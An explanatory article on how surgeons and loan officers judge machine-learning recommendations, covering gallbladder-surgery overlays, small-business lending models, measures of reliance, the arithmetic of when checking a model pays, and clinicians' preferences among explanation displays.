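# How surgeons and financial managers decide whether to act on a model's recommendation

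## What does it mean for an expert to check a model's recommendation?

Decision support is software that proposes an action and leaves the decision to a person. In hospitals and lending companies, the proposal increasingly comes from a machine-learning model, a program that derives its rules from patterns in past cases. A recommendation is any output that proposes or implies an action, such as a coloured area on a surgeon's screen, a risk score, or advice to decline a loan. Researchers in medicine, finance and computing study how experts respond to these recommendations, and in particular whether the expert and the model together do better than the model alone.

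An expert checks a model's recommendation by comparing it with evidence that did not come from the model. Surgeons in an operating theatre and managers in a lending office have very different amounts of this evidence, and very different amounts of time to use it.

### The surgeon and the loan officer

Laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder through small cuts with the help of a camera, is one of the most common operations in general surgery. Surgeons fear injuring the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. In *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026) put the rate of major injuries at roughly 0.15–0.36%. In one analysis of 252 injuries, 97% were caused primarily by a visual illusion rather than by clumsiness. Typically, the surgeon cuts a main duct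 after mistaking it for the small cystic duct, which must be cut to remove the gallbladder.

Overlays are meant to prevent this mistake. According to a copy of the registry entry for a randomised trial in Toronto, posted on the website Syfrah, a monitor shows the live camera picture with green over tissue that is safe to dissect and red over tissue that is not, and the surgeon can have the models turned off at any point. The colours are not standard. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Keio University in Tokyo that colours the area calling for caution green and the gallbladder's surface blue. A surgeon who moved between the two hospitals would have to relearn what green means.

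The model's only input is two-dimensional video. The surgeon also has the feel of the tissue, the patient's preoperative scans and history, and knowledge of how anatomy varies. These make up the surgeon's private information, which is what an expert knows about the case that the model does not.

Surgeons often don't find out at once whether a cut was right. *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system* (Mantke, Hafkesbrink and colleagues, 2026) examined 106 bile duct injuries in German liability files and found that surgeons had noticed only 30.2% of them during the operation. Liability files over-represent cases that ended badly. *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports a figure of 66% among 65 patients referred to one Queensland hospital, and *Post-cholecystectomy Bile Duct Injury in Mexico* cites a cohort in which it was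 17%. These figures vary too widely for any one of them to deserve much weight, but in all three samples many surgeons finished the operation without knowing about the injury. Of the 74 people in the German files whose injury was discovered afterwards, 71 had another operation. Four of the 106 died.

The loan officer's screen shows an estimate of default risk and advice to decline. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that lends to small businesses in roughly this way. Its model uses more than 20,000 variables to produce a report that recommends approval or denial, an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer then spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, makes the decision and records the reasons. The meeting brings out what lenders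 call soft information, such as why the applicant got into a lawsuit, whether the family would help in a bad year, and what lay behind an odd month in the cash flow.

The officer can learn whether an applicant repays only by making the loan, and then only over months. Rejected applications have no repayment outcome, and they can outnumber the loans. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lending platform, which contain 53,367 loans (8,644 of them defaults) and 337,277 rejected applications. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. Statistical methods known as reject inference estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, but the paper concludes that this bank's data cannot settle the question.

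The lender loses money when a borrower defaults. It also loses some interest when an officer refuses a good borrower, who goes without the loan, but the refusal doesn't count against the officer. Since July 2024, the Zhejiang company has explicitly counted the quality of approved loans, including defaults, when it evaluates its officers. It can't count the good borrowers they turned away because, as Chen and colleagues explain, data-protection rules forbid it to keep information on rejected applications.

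### Trust, reliance and the four cases

Trust is what an expert believes or feels about a model, while reliance is what the expert does with its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, separates the two because they often diverge. People may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or think highly of one mainly because it agrees with them. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to observe people's behaviour to measure reliance.

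*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which explaining a model's answer made people more confident but no more accurate. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles first alone, then with the model's answer in view, then with an explanation of that answer as well. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the model's answer and stayed flat, at 48.8%, when they saw the explanation. Their confidence in their own answers, on a five-point scale, barely changed when the model's answer appeared (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. Ideally, people's trust would be calibrated, meaning it would rise and fall with the system's real reliability in the case at hand.

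Whether reliance was a good idea depends on whether the advice was right. That gives four cases.

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. An expert relies on a model appropriately by following it when its advice is correct and overriding it when its advice is wrong.

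In the table's terms, a loan officer who over-relies on advice to decline turns away someone who would have repaid, and nothing further happens. An officer who under-relies on it makes a loan that goes bad, with the officer's own written reasons attached. Only the second mistake is visible, so a cautious officer has a motive to follow advice to decline whether or not the advice is good. The consequences are different for a surgeon, who may sever a duct after accepting a wrong green patch but will usually just dissect more slowly after rejecting a right one.

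One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Not every accepted error comes from this habit. For example, a surgeon who examines the tissue carefully and still reaches the same wrong conclusion as the overlay has over-relied without automation bias. Cosma and colleagues worry about a subtler version, in which a confident but incorrect overlay fixes a false picture of the anatomy in the surgeon's mind, so that everything the surgeon sees afterwards seems to fit. The opposite habit is algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid a model's advice even where following it would improve the result. One of the Zhejiang loan officers told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model".

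Actual decisions do not always fit the cells, because an expert can depart from a recommendation by degrees instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. The officers in that company, for example, approved an average of 161,846 yuan where the model recommended 126,947, and charged 14.51% interest where it recommended 18.15%.

### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which the person's final answer matches the advice. The switching rate is the share of decisions in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. Measuring it requires a first answer, so most experiments now have people decide alone before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

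For numerical judgements, researchers can calculate how far a person moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a loan officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 10%, the model's estimate is 30%, and the officer settles on 15%. The weight of advice is (15 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.25, so the officer has moved a quarter of the way towards the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the officer adopted it. The weight is undefined when the model's estimate equals the officer's first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero.

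None of the three measures takes into account whether the model was right. A weight of 0.25 is too low if the model was right and too high if it was badly wrong. An expert who agrees with the model 95% of the time may be carefully checking an excellent model, or may have stopped checking.

Final accuracy does take the truth into account, but it can hide how people respond to a model's errors. Sonoda and colleagues showed short surgical videos to ten trainee surgeons and asked whether a given point was safe to cut. Correct answers rose from 58% without the overlay to 90% with it. This large gain in a small pilot shows that the overlay helped, but not whether the trainees could spot a bad overlay, because the score combines the cases in which the overlay was right with any in which it was wrong.

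A sharper method is to look only at cases where either the person's first answer or the model's advice was right, but not both. Raees and Papangelis use "relative AI reliance" for whether the person switched from a wrong answer to right advice, and "relative self-reliance" for whether the person kept a right answer despite wrong advice. The method leaves out cases where the expert and the model agreed from the start. This is sensible, because a loan officer who would have declined a loan anyway hasn't shown that they can judge the model.

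There is a catch in applying this research to surgeons and bankers: 20 of those 22 experiments used lay people.

### When checking pays

Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations on yes-or-no decisions, and 80 are right. An expert accepts 72 of the right recommendations and rejects 8. Of the 20 wrong ones, the expert accepts 12 and rejects 8. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer, so the expert ends with 72 + 8 = 80 right answers. The expert would also have gotten 80 right by accepting every recommendation without checking any.

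This expert spots errors better than chance. Eight of the sixteen rejections fell on errors, whereas random rejections would have hit about three. But the other eight fell on right advice, and each of those cancelled the gain from rejecting an error, so checking left the number of right answers unchanged. Checking adds right answers only when more than half of the rejections fall on errors.

The same result in symbols shows why good models are hard to check. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones the expert rejects and *f* the share of right ones the expert rejects. The expert's final accuracy is

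*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

and this exceeds *p* only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pf*. In the example *c* is 40% and *f* is 10%. Give the same expert, with the same habits, a model that is right 60% of the time, and final accuracy rises to 70%. Give the expert a model that is right 95% of the time and it falls to 87.5%, well below what blind obedience would have achieved. Nothing about the expert has changed. Errors have become so rare that even a modest rate of false suspicion swamps the ones the expert catches.

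A second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, again with non-experts, came close to the break-even case. The researchers chose puzzles so that the model was right on six out of ten. Participants who saw the model's probabilities for each option agreed with 75.8% of its right answers. When the model was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the correct one 37.5% of the time. They scored 60.5%, against 60% for the model alone. Because these puzzles had more than two options, participants who spotted an error still had to find the right answer, just as a surgeon who distrusts a green patch must still decide where to cut.

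The evidence from lending is mixed. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which most lenders' overrides were either no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. If a model is right 80% of the time, a random override does harm four times out of five. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers decided more accurately when the researcher encouraged them to question the model. At the Zhejiang company, the average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan under the officers' decisions, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the model. But the officers' changes lowered the value of about 43% of loans. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the model's terms, which nobody can verify.

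The officers' changes added more value when their notes recorded soft information from the meeting, and less when they had asked again for hard data that the model had already processed. This is what one would expect if checking means bringing in new information, because going over the same figures again gives an officer little reason to be right where the model was wrong.

Some errors are worse than others, but this arithmetic counts them all equally. One severed duct is worse than many needless pauses, so a check may be worth making even if it doesn't reduce the total number of errors. How far this should shift the point at which an expert overrides the model depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

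### What a system can offer in support

Besides private information, the expert has whatever the system supplies alongside the recommendation. These are its stated grounds, and they come in several forms.

A confidence figure is a probability attached to the model's output, such as a 20% risk of default. A loan officer can take it literally only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 20 in 100 of the applicants given a 20% risk do default. The officer can then learn from it how often such applicants default, but not why the model produced that figure.

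Feature attribution addresses why a model produced its output by assigning each input a share of it. For example, it might attribute part of a risk score to last year's late payments and part to a short trading history. Two common methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around the case being examined, and SHAP, which averages what each input adds to the output across many combinations of the other inputs.

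For images, the counterpart is a saliency map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the picture most affected the output. One way to make it, used by Cohen and colleagues, is to cover each patch of the image in turn and record how much the output changes. A saliency map is easy to confuse with the surgeon's safety overlay, which also colours a picture. The green patch on the safety overlay is the recommendation itself, while a saliency map would show which pixels led the model to colour that patch green.

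A system can also show past patients or borrowers with similar data and known outcomes. The expert can then judge whether those cases are really comparable to the current one. In lending, some outcomes are missing because lenders have repayment records only for people who got a loan, and they may have refused the applicants most similar to a doubtful one.

A written rationale gives reasons in prose, and a language model now usually writes it. It is the easiest of these explanations to read but perhaps also the most likely to mislead, because a fluent paragraph can make a wrong answer look reasonable and may not describe the computation behind the score. Cited evidence requires less trust because the expert can check it. If the system points to a paragraph in a clinical guideline or a line in the applicant's bank statement, the expert can check whether it is there and whether it supports the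 advice.

### Auditing one recommendation and validating a model

Here, an audit is an expert's check of a single recommendation, though the word often refers to an outside inspection of a whole system. The expert does it at the operating table or the desk, before anyone knows the right answer. Validation happens before deployment, when testers measure the model's error rate on many cases whose answers they already know. In the worked example, validation shows that 80 of every 100 recommendations are correct, and the expert audits a recommendation to find out whether it is among the other 20.

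Validating a model is very different from having an expert check its recommendations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early validation step in which several models ran during three gallbladder operations in Strasbourg. The software worked on a second copy of the video signal, and the surgeons received none of its predictions, so they had nothing to accept or reject. The researchers wanted to know whether the system would malfunction, and it did not.

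Most surgical models have not even got that far. Of 39 studies that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, 24 had tested a model only on recorded material or within the institution that developed it, six had used one in a live operating room, and one had followed a system after deployment. None showed that patients suffered fewer bile duct injuries.

Experts still need to audit a model that has been thoroughly validated. When researchers tested one model for marking safe and unsafe zones outside its original setting, it classified about 92% of the picture correctly but found only about half of the tissue that was safe to dissect. The 92% came largely from background, which is easy to classify and which no surgeon would cut. Other researchers ran the same model on videos of 11 operations that had ended in bile duct injury, and some of the movements that caused the injuries fell inside the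 zone it marked as safe. Lenders face a similar problem over time, because a model trained in calm years may fail when the economy changes. Khoei (2026) proposes in *When Models Fail* that this is one reason many car lenders still employ human underwriters.

An expert's own experience cannot replace validation either. A surgeon who has followed an overlay through thirty uneventful operations has learned very little about the risk of an injury that happens in fewer than four operations in a thousand.

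Sometimes an expert has almost nothing to check a model's recommendation against. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* describes a stomach cancer operation in which the edge of the colon was indistinct on the ordinary monitor. The model's overlay showed the edge clearly, and the surgeon divided the tissue beside it without damaging the colon. But the overlay was most useful where the surgeon could not see the edge well, so the surgeon could do little to check it by eye. A decision like that rests mainly on how the model has performed in earlier cases.

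## What do surgeons and finance professionals say they need before they act?

Surgeons who see a model's overlay mostly want to know how sure the model is. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons a still picture from an operation on the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain that surgeons reach through the nose. The tumours lie close to vital nerves and blood vessels, including the carotid arteries. The model's overlay outlined the structures in the picture, and surgeons also saw one of five displays meant to help them judge the outlines.

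The surgeons rated each display from 1 to 5 on five statements, including whether it had enough detail and whether it showed how accurate the model's output was.

| Display | What it shows | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | Colours over each structure, dark blue where the model is certain and yellow-green where it is not | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | One percentage per structure, averaged over its area | 4.08 |
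| Scene similarity score | One percentage for how closely the whole picture matches the images that trained the model | 3.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | The two most similar training images, with their similarity scores | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | Colours over the parts of the picture that most affected the output | 3.62 |

When the surgeons ranked the five displays together with an overlay that had nothing added, the two certainty displays again came first. Neither the saliency map nor the similar images ranked significantly above the overlay alone. The surgeons differed a good deal, however. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement was 0.17 for their ratings and 0.31 for their rankings.

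Their comments explain the order. A surgeon who sees a yellow-green patch along the inner edge of the carotid artery on a certainty map knows not to follow the outline too closely there, and can slow down or check the artery's position with an ultrasound probe. A saliency map doesn't show where the outline may be wrong, because a region can strongly influence the model's output and still be mislabeled. "You know it is looking there but not whether it's confident", one surgeon wrote. Another complained that the saliency map emphasized the obvious borders over the transitional areas, where the danger is greatest.

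The surgeons also had doubts about the model's certainty scores. One asked whether "75% certain" was good enough to drill next to the carotid. Another expected to accept 80% if the other structures scored in the 60s but reject it if they scored in the 90s, although the risk would be the same. Some found the map too cluttered for live surgery, while others disliked looking away from the operation to read numbers. Several wanted to switch between the map and the numbers.

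A more serious problem is that a model can be certain and wrong. Khan and colleagues point out that the certainty scores surgeons have so far used in live operations reflect how ambiguous a picture is to the model, not how familiar it is. Anatomy unlike anything in the training images could therefore get a high certainty score. Methods that measure familiarity directly are often slow because they have to run the model several times on each video frame. The scene similarity score was meant to warn surgeons when a picture was unfamiliar to the model, but they found a single number for the whole picture too vague, and one objected that what counts as similar for the model may not be similar at all.

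The displays were also mock-ups. The researchers drew the colours by hand and made up plausible percentages, and the surgeons did not have to decide anything. The surgeons still gave the certainty score 4.38 out of 5 for showing how accurate the model was, the highest mark any display received on any statement. A certainty score shows how accurate a model is only if it is calibrated, and no model produced these scores. The survey is good evidence of what surgeons would like to see, but not of whether they would operate better with it.

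### Help with seeing rather than deciding

Surgeons would rather have help recognising anatomy than advice on what to do. In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 surgeons in 19 countries, starting with participants in a course in Utrecht. The surgeons saw pairs of images from robot-assisted removals of the oesophagus, one plain and one overlaid with a model's output, and rated how useful each function would be. Anatomy recognition scored 4.57 out of 5, and detection of structures at risk scored 4.45. Guidance on decisions scored 3.51, slightly more than identifying the current step of the operation (3.36). Only 12 of the 53 usually operate with a robot, so most were judging images of a technique they don't usually use.

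In the same survey, 75.5% said they were confident about relying on clinically validated AI tools during surgery, though 79.2% had never used any AI tool during surgery. The question about confidence specified tools that had passed clinical studies or won approval, and few models for gallbladder surgery met that condition when Cosma and colleagues reviewed them. The 75.5% is therefore better read as willingness to rely on a model once it is validated than as confidence in the models surgeons can get today.

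Doctors at the University of Florida welcomed software's estimates of surgical risk but did not want it to advise for or against an operation. One said of such advice, "That feels icky to me". *Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance* (Davidson, Ray and colleagues, 2025) describes 11 design sessions with 20 surgeons and anaesthesiologists; 11 of the doctors were still in training. They discussed MySurgeryRisk, which uses a patient's electronic record to predict the risk of nine complications after surgery, such as sepsis, kidney injury and death within 30 days.

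One group had a good statistical reason for this. The model was trained only on patients who had surgery, so it had no data on how patients fare when surgeons decide not to operate. Lenders have a similar gap because they don't see whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. MySurgeryRisk can estimate the risk of operating, but the decision also depends on the risk of not operating.

Still, a risk estimate can change a decision without any explicit advice. The Florida doctors already use numbers from other calculators to prepare patients, for instance by mentioning a 30% chance of not going home after surgery, and they said these conversations lead some families to reconsider the operation.

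Part of the resistance to a model's advice concerns responsibility for the result. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands for *Clinicians' Voice*. One distinguished trusting a device from taking responsibility for acting on it, and asked how anyone could feel comfortable with that responsibility "when it's not your own thought". Better accuracy would not remove this objection, because the clinician would still be responsible for acting on reasoning that was not their own.

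Clinicians also trust models less when patients are sicker. In a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* found that 75% would trust AI for stable patients on a ward, but only 47% for ward patients who were getting worse and 44% for patients in intensive care. Strong distrust rose from 2% for stable patients to 12% for those in intensive care. This is reasonable if errors do more harm in intensive care, but the survey asked about AI in general, so the answers can't reflect how well a particular model performs on each group.

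### Proof before the tool arrives

Much of what clinicians ask for concerns the tool in general rather than the case in front of them. Before they start using it, they want to know why the hospital is adopting it and whether it has helped patients elsewhere.

For *Meaningful Transparency for Clinicians*, Schor, Kallina and colleagues (2024) worked with 15 gynaecologists in the Netherlands and Britain, using the example of a model that helps diagnose ovarian cancer from scans. Ten gynaecologists sorted cards bearing 28 published recommendations for explainable AI into categories, then arranged the categories on a wall by how much each mattered and when they would need it. Six, including one of the ten, discussed the result in interviews. The gynaecologists placed the case for having the model above an explanation of how it works. They also added a category that the recommendations lacked,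 for evidence of benefit, side effects and outcomes for patients.

One of these gynaecologists imagined a screen that would show plenty of background at first and, after about ten uses, reduce it to a small question mark in the corner. "If I trust the system, I'm fine", he said, but he added that one of his colleagues always wanted the background. The weakness of this plan is that a doctor who decides in the first ten cases whether to trust the system has little reason to reconsider when the scanner or the mix of patients changes.

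Published evidence that a model works can make up for a lack of explanation. The Florida doctors already used a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons, which takes 20 facts about a patient and estimates the chance of each of 18 bad outcomes. One surgeon recalled reading the validation papers, finding that they fitted, and concluding, "okay, fine, I'll use this black box". In the Dutch interviews, three of the eight clinicians who discussed trust said it would follow automatically once a device had been tested and certified, as it does with laboratory equipment. About half of the 11 interviewees brought up training data, sample size or validation without being asked.

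Other groups also want evidence that a system works. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six healthcare professionals and surveyed 41, who ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in whether to trust a system, though they still wanted explanations. In *Is accuracy enough?*, a study of clinical neurophysiology, staff and patients said their trust depended on documented performance and on training data that represent the patients concerned. Some staff had worked with AI systems that performed badly and trusted other systems less as a result.

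The Florida doctors also wanted local evidence, because published studies describe other hospitals' patients. The new feature they requested most often was a personal dashboard comparing the complications MySurgeryRisk had predicted for their own patients with those that occurred. This would show surgeons whether the model tends to overestimate or underestimate risk for the operations they perform. It would take a long time to show much about rare complications.

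### Reasons for one patient

Clinicians want reasons for individual predictions, and they find those reasons useful when they can compare them with what they know about the patient. The Florida doctors asked which variables went into each risk, how much each one counted, and how the software treated old or missing data. One surgeon wondered what would happen if the cholesterol results were more than a year out of date.

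Surgeons have good reason to ask to see a model's inputs because, they say, patient records are often wrong. Medication lists are out of date, and results from other hospitals are missing. The records rarely include some of the most important facts, such as whether the patient can climb stairs or walk around the block. A doctor who has just talked to the patient can catch a wrong input, but only if the software displays it. For this purpose, a plain list of the inputs with their dates might work almost as well as a sophisticated explanation.

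The doctors also wanted to know which risks they could reduce. They imagined asking how the predicted risk would change if the patient stopped smoking or lowered their blood sugar. The answer would help them decide whether to delay the operation. One surgeon said that being told a risk is raised, without being told the causes, "doesn't help me".

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) compared three ways of explaining a model's prediction. They interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven blood values to predict whether a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. All 15 saw the same patient's prediction with all three explanations. A SHAP bar chart showed each blood value's share of the predicted risk. Counterfactuals showed small changes to the inputs that would change the prediction.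 An anchor gave a short rule stating conditions on two of the blood values under which the model gives this result.

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first. They liked how quickly they could read the bars, but they wanted the chart to show normal ranges and, above all, trends. "An 83% probability alone tells me little", said one cardiologist, who would call the patient at once if the figure had risen tenfold. Eight of the 15 wanted to combine explanations, and one suggested showing SHAP by default, with the counterfactuals available in one click.

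Six participants misread the counterfactuals, taking the three example rows for measurements of the patient at three different times. Others saw that the examples could suggest the wrong treatment. If the predicted risk falls when haemoglobin is higher, a doctor might be tempted to give a blood transfusion, which one cardiologist said would be the wrong step. A counterfactual shows how the model's output changes when an input changes, which may differ from what would happen to the patient. The "what if he quits smoking" feature that the Florida doctors wanted would carry the same risk.

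Feature attribution came first among these German clinicians, while saliency maps came last among the neurosurgeons, probably because of what the explanations show. A bar labelled "creatinine" refers to something a cardiologist already has views about, whereas a coloured patch on a surgical picture only marks a place the surgeon is already looking at. The results also depend on the options offered, and Haas and colleagues did not include a certainty display. Clinicians in the Dutch interviews, which also covered SHAP and counterfactuals, also preferred attribution but asked for a measure of certainty as well.

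There is reason to be wary of the enthusiasm for SHAP. Ten of the 15 participants in the German study said that the chart matched their own clinical reasoning. That is reassuring, but a chart that fits a cardiologist's expectations may also discourage further checking. Nine of the 15 responded favourably when the interviewer asked what they could learn from the chart about the model's accuracy. But a SHAP chart contains no information about accuracy, because it breaks down wrong predictions in the same way as right ones. One of the Dutch clinicians was more suspicious of such tidy charts and asked, "is it really then that simple?"

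### What experts ask for and what they trust

These requests all come from people imagining how they would use a tool. What they say they need may differ from what wins their trust, and neither will necessarily help them decide well.

Experts seldom list familiarity as a requirement, but it may influence their trust. *Perceptions of health care perceptions regarding trust in medical artificial intelligence* describes a study of Spanish health professionals that used four clinical scenarios. Participants who were more familiar with the technology tended to trust it more, and doctors and younger participants were more accepting than others. Familiarity may increase trust, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to try it. If familiarity does increase trust, a hospital could raise its staff's trust in a poor model just by exposing them to it for long enough.

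Surgeons also say they rely on colleagues. *Surgeons' perspectives on artificial intelligence to support clinical decision-making* (Cobianchi, Piccolo and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 650 trauma and emergency surgeons in late 2021 and 2022. They rated training, clinical guidelines and meetings with colleagues from other specialties above 4 out of 5 as aids to decision-making. They rated machine learning and AI 3.56, and their opinions varied more on this than on any other item. The ratings are now old for this field, and 39% of the respondents worked in Italy. Surgeons' reliance on colleagues has probably changed less since then than their opinion of AI. A trainee neurosurgeon in the Florida sessions described depending on senior surgeons who would put a risk at under 1%, and wondering, "did you make that up?" Doctors in those sessions also wanted to see the variables and weights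 behind a model's estimate.

Asking experts what they require invites them to name reasons they could defend, and validation is a very good reason to rely on a model. Familiarity may also affect how they feel about the model without their noticing, so it would be too harsh to conclude that they ask for validation and then go by habit and their colleagues' opinions. Still, a developer who supplies everything on the list can't assume that doctors will use the tool, or that doctors who use it have checked the items on it.

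People do not necessarily change their requests when they learn more. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes work with a mixed panel of health professionals, patients, administrators and software developers at a European university hospital. At the start, 13 of 29 respondents had never come across the idea of AI transparency, but 25 of 29 rated it important. After they learned what explanations can and cannot do, their requests stayed much the same. The paper attributes the requests to the clinical stakes and a wish for human oversight, not to ignorance of the technology. This is plausible because the things the panel mentioned most at the start included the source of the information and whether a person had reviewed it, which an explanation of the algorithm does not provide.

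Experts can also fail to ask for something because they don't know they lack it. The Florida doctors used the existing risk calculator mainly for patients they already suspected of being at high risk, partly because entering the data by hand takes so long. Yet an earlier comparison that Davidson and colleagues cite found that doctors consistently estimated lower risks than MySurgeryRisk did, and that the software predicted every complication except cardiovascular ones better than the doctors. If so, some of the patients who would benefit most from a warning look healthy, and a surgeon wouldn't think of running the calculator for them. MySurgeryRisk would address this problem by calculating its scores automatically, though few surgeons would have identified the problem themselves.

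Trust is a poor guide to what experts need. According to the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, clinicians who trusted AI more were consistently more likely to accept its recommendations, but clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. A display that raises trust will therefore tend to make clinicians accept more of both.

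Interviews and surveys remain the best way to learn some things. For example, doctors read the rows of counterfactuals as a timeline, which would have been hard to predict from the mathematics. The neurosurgeon's question about 75% also points to a real gap, since a certainty score without a threshold leaves the surgeon with the hardest judgement, which is whether the score is high enough to act on.

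### Lenders and investors

None of these studies asked anyone in finance what they need before they act. The needs of credit officers, portfolio managers, analysts and risk managers can be inferred from their work, but this is weaker evidence than an interview, and their own answers might well be different.

A risk score alone doesn't give the Zhejiang loan officers anything to write down when they record their reasons, and a full account of a model with thousands of variables would be unreadable. They could use a short list of the factors that most affected the score, in terms an applicant would recognise. An officer who learns that a lawsuit raised the score can ask about it in the meeting and find out something that wasn't in the model's data. A portfolio manager who must defend a trade to a client or an investment committee seems to need much the same thing.

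Lenders and investors also have more reason than surgeons to ask when a model was tested, because a recession changes how borrowers behave but does not change patients' anatomy. A risk manager would want to see results from a downturn, or be told that there are none. Surgeons may also use a model in conditions it was not tested in, such as when a hospital buys new cameras or treats different patients. They can usually see that a camera is new, but a credit officer may not know that the economy has turned until borrowers start to default.

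The origin of the data also matters, because a lending model's estimates are least certain for the kinds of applicant the lender used to refuse. A plain statement of where the model should not be used would help a loan officer, perhaps for new industries or for loans much larger than those in its records. The scene similarity score in the neurosurgeons' survey serves a similar purpose, but a loan officer has time to read a sentence explaining what is unfamiliar.

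Asking lenders what they need would probably run into the same problem as asking doctors. A loan officer might sincerely tell an interviewer that they need more documents, but the results at the Zhejiang company suggest that a better conversation with the applicant would help more.

### Why the demands differ

A neurosurgeon wants a percentage and a loan officer needs a paragraph in large part because they have different amounts of time. A surgeon mid-operation has only seconds to read a display and can't put down the instruments to do it. Surgeons therefore need the evidence about the model before the operation, and the screen should show only a warning about the current image. A loan officer with half an hour can examine the reasons for a recommendation.

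But how long a decision can wait seems to be a better guide to what a display should contain than the profession of the person making it. The Florida doctors expected to use MySurgeryRisk mostly in clinic, often two to four weeks before an operation, and they wanted to open each risk and see what was behind it. In this they were more like the loan officer than like a surgeon who is operating. A trader who must respond to a price within seconds would presumably have more in common with the operating surgeon.

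Surgeons and finance professionals also differ in how quickly they can learn from their own cases. Many complications appear within days or weeks of surgery, so a dashboard comparing predicted and actual complications is a practical request. A similar dashboard for a credit officer would fill up slowly and would leave out applicants who were refused but would have repaid. Investors see prices every day, but luck affects prices so much that a good month is weak evidence that the model works. People who learn slowly from their own cases must rely more on other people's tests, so they have more reason to ask how those tests were done.

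Finally, surgeons and loan officers have to explain their decisions to different people at different times. Surgeons explain the risks before an operation, and the Florida doctors wanted figures that would help patients and their families grasp those risks. During the operation, surgeons do not have to justify each cut to anyone. Loan officers record their reasons after they decide, in a file that a manager may read if the loan goes bad, and in some countries a refused applicant also has a legal right to an explanation. A surgeon can therefore find a well-tested percentage useful even if it comes without reasons, but a loan officer given only the percentage still has to write reasons in the file, and may write ones that played no part in the model's recommendation.

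## How often do experts catch a wrong recommendation?

In *The surgeon in the loop* (Morais et al., *Surgical Endoscopy*, 2026), surgeons accepted most of the wrong recommendations they were shown. According to a published summary, 19 surgeons viewed 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations and judged mock overlays that proposed where to cut. They accepted 76.9% of the correct overlays and 60.6% of the wrong ones (43 of 71).

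The surgeons accepted correct overlays more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

### What the acceptance rates imply

Put the other way round, the surgeons caught 39.4% of the wrong overlays and rejected 23.1% of the correct ones. Let *p* again be the share of recommendations that are right. If rejecting a wrong overlay always led to the right choice, surgeons who reviewed every overlay would end up right in this share of cases:

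0.769*p* + 0.394(1 − *p*)

This score exceeds *p*, the score for following every overlay, only when *p* is below 0.394/0.625, or about 63%. With a model that is right 80% of the time, review would lower the surgeons' score from 80% to 69%.

The 63% break-even point is rough because it rests on 71 judgements of wrong overlays. Even if those judgements were all independent, the true acceptance rate for wrong overlays could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 71%, which would put the break-even point between about 56% and 69%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the judgements came from only 19 people. Still, few hospitals would buy a model that was right less than 69% of the time, so across this whole range, if all errors count equally, surgeons who perform like this would make a good model's results less accurate by reviewing them.

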